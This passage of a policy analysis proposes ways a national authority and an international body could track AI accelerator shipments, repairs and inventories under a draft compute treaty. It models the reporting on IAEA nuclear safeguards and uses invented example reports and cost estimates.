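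The store could be large. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) projects that operators would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to cope with GPU failures. For a campus with 20,000 accelerators, that would be 1,000 to 4,000 extra accelerators. Not all of them would be in the store, since an operator can also keep spare servers installed. Three of the 63 servers in Lablup's cluster were spares.

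But if the store were a separate area, every replacement would be a reportable transfer. In nuclear practice, a state may divide an IAEA area into smaller ones for its own records. Similarly, the national authority could track accelerators between the store and the racks, while an international body would receive reports only when they left the campus.

### A chip transfer report

A chip version of the inventory change report could use five codes:

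| Code | Meaning | When the operator reports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SH | Shipment to another area | By the end of the next working day |
| RC | Receipt from another area | By the end of the next working day |
| RO | Accelerator sent away for repair or replacement | Logged the same day and reported monthly |
| RI | Accelerator back from repair, or its replacement | Logged the same day and reported monthly |
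| SC | Accelerator scrapped | Monthly, with proof of destruction |

The deadline for reporting shipments and receipts is much shorter than the nuclear one because inspectors would use the register to choose which chips to check. Under the IAEA's deadline of 30 days after the end of the month, a move would go unreported for about 45 days on average if operators filed at the last moment. If 5 percent of accelerators moved each year, the register would list about 0.6 percent at the wrong address at any time. Inspectors who checked 300 accelerators at random would then have an 84 percent chance of finding at least one missing from its listed address, even if nobody had cheated. If the delay were three days, the chance would fall to 12 percent.

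Repairs are frequent and small, so they need a different arrangement. *SIGMA* (2025), a study of a cluster with about 2,000 accelerators, found that outside servicing schedules were the main limit on the speed of server repairs, so some accelerators may be missing from their racks for a long time. The operator could log each departure the same day in a file that it can't alter later. Inspectors who found an empty slot could then look for the accelerator in the log, while the authority would receive a monthly summary.

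Shipments of up to 16 H100-equivalents could go into the monthly summary as well. That matches the draft treaty's limit for unmonitored hardware, and 16 H100s would take two years to reach the training limit. Small moves should not be exempt, because a company could otherwise send out one server at a time. The threshold should also be in units of computing power, since one server with eight B200s is equivalent to 20 H100s.

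Here is how the two ends might report a truckload from East to West. The company and the numbers are invented.

| Field | Shipment report | Receipt report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report number | EAST-0041 | WEST-0027 |
| Operator | Example Cloud | Example Cloud |
| Code | SH | RC |
| Date of shipment or receipt | 2 February 2027 | 4 February 2027 |
| Date filed | 3 February 2027 | 5 February 2027 |
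| From | East campus | East campus |
| To | West campus | West campus |
| Expected arrival | 4 February 2027 | blank |
| Model | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia H100 |
| Packing | 64 servers of 8 | 63 servers of 8 |
| Number of accelerators | 512 | 504 |
| H100-equivalents | 512 | 504 |
| Serial numbers | File with 512 numbers | File with 504 numbers |
| How identified | K | L |
| Truck seal | 7731 | 7731, unbroken |
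| Matching shipment report | blank | EAST-0041 |
| New user? | No | No |
| Corrects report | blank | blank |

The "how identified" field corresponds to the measurement basis in a nuclear report. K means a check of the accelerator's secret key confirmed its identity, and L means staff scanned a label. N would mean the receiver had copied the number from the shipper. When the truck arrives, the servers are off, so West can only scan labels. After installing the servers, West would also check the keys, which would expose replicas with copied labels.

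Unlike the receiver of a nuclear shipment, West should report the number it found instead of the shipper's figure, because it can count accelerators exactly. In the example, comparing the two files identifies the eight missing accelerators. The unbroken seal suggests that their server was never loaded onto the truck, so investigators would start at East's loading dock.

The "new user" field would make the form useful for export control, but the operator would also have to report a change of user when the hardware doesn't move.

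### Inventories without transfer reports

A government could set a simpler rule that requires every data center to list its accelerators by serial number on the same two dates each year, but not to report moves. The country would then have 100 filings a year instead of about 1,400. They would contain 2,000,000 serial numbers, but software can collect those of running accelerators. If staff had to scan all 125,000 servers by hand at one minute each, the two inventories would take about 4,200 hours a year.

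Two consecutive inventories show which accelerators have changed sites or disappeared, even if a company forgets to report a move. Inventories also reveal some borrowing, because an accelerator can't be at both East and West on the same date.

The disadvantage is the time between lists. A state could remove 5,000 H100s on 2 February and return them before 1 August. In that time, the chips could perform about 77 times as many operations at half speed as the draft treaty allows for one training run. Inspectors might notice in April that the chips were missing, but the operator could say they had recently been moved.

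Monthly inventories would shorten the wait but raise the number of entries to 12 million a year. A month would still be long enough to violate the draft treaty, which would take 5,000 H100s only 2.3 days. A delay of several months might be acceptable for a limit on how much hardware a company may own.

Transfer reports can't replace inventories, however, because operators will forget to report some moves. A government that could afford only one of the two should start with inventories.

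### Prior notice of large moves

Alternatively, the authority could require notice only before a company moves many accelerators at once, say 1,000 or more. If half of the 50,000 relocated accelerators travelled in groups of 1,000, the authority would receive 25 notices a year, about one every two weeks. Inspectors could attend every move, seal the trucks and count the accelerators on arrival. The IAEA's handbook lists transfers within a country among the events that a national authority might ask operators to notify it of.

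Companies could avoid the rule by splitting a move of 1,000 accelerators into two of 500, so the threshold would have to apply to the total moved over several months. The other 25,000 relocated accelerators would not appear in any notice. A company hiding a large move would not announce it either, and inspectors would need an inventory to discover it.

The draft treaty's rule of 14 days' notice and approval for every transfer would be much more demanding. If it covered repairs, someone would have to approve the departure of about 90 faulty accelerators a day from the imagined country. The delay itself would cost less than one might expect. If each repair took two weeks longer, about 1,270 more accelerators would be out of use at any time:

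33,000 × 14 ÷ 365 = 1,266

That is 0.13 percent of the country's stock, which is small compared with the 5 to 20 percent that operators may already need as spare capacity. The approvals would be the greater burden, but the international body could reduce it by giving standing permission for repairs at workshops it inspects.

| | Consignment reports | Inventories twice a year | Notice of moves of 1,000 or more |
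| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filings a year | about 1,400 | 100 | 25 |
| When a loss in transit shows up | Within days | After up to six months | On arrival if inspectors attend |
| Relocations not reported individually | None between campuses | All | Half |
| Can inspectors check a claim that chips have just moved? | Yes | Not until the next inventory | Only for large moves |

Inventories and notices of large moves would require only 125 filings a year and could be enough for a country where inspectors come only on inventory dates. Consignment reports are worth the extra work if inspectors also arrive unannounced between inventories, because an operator has to explain a missing accelerator on the spot only during those unannounced visits.
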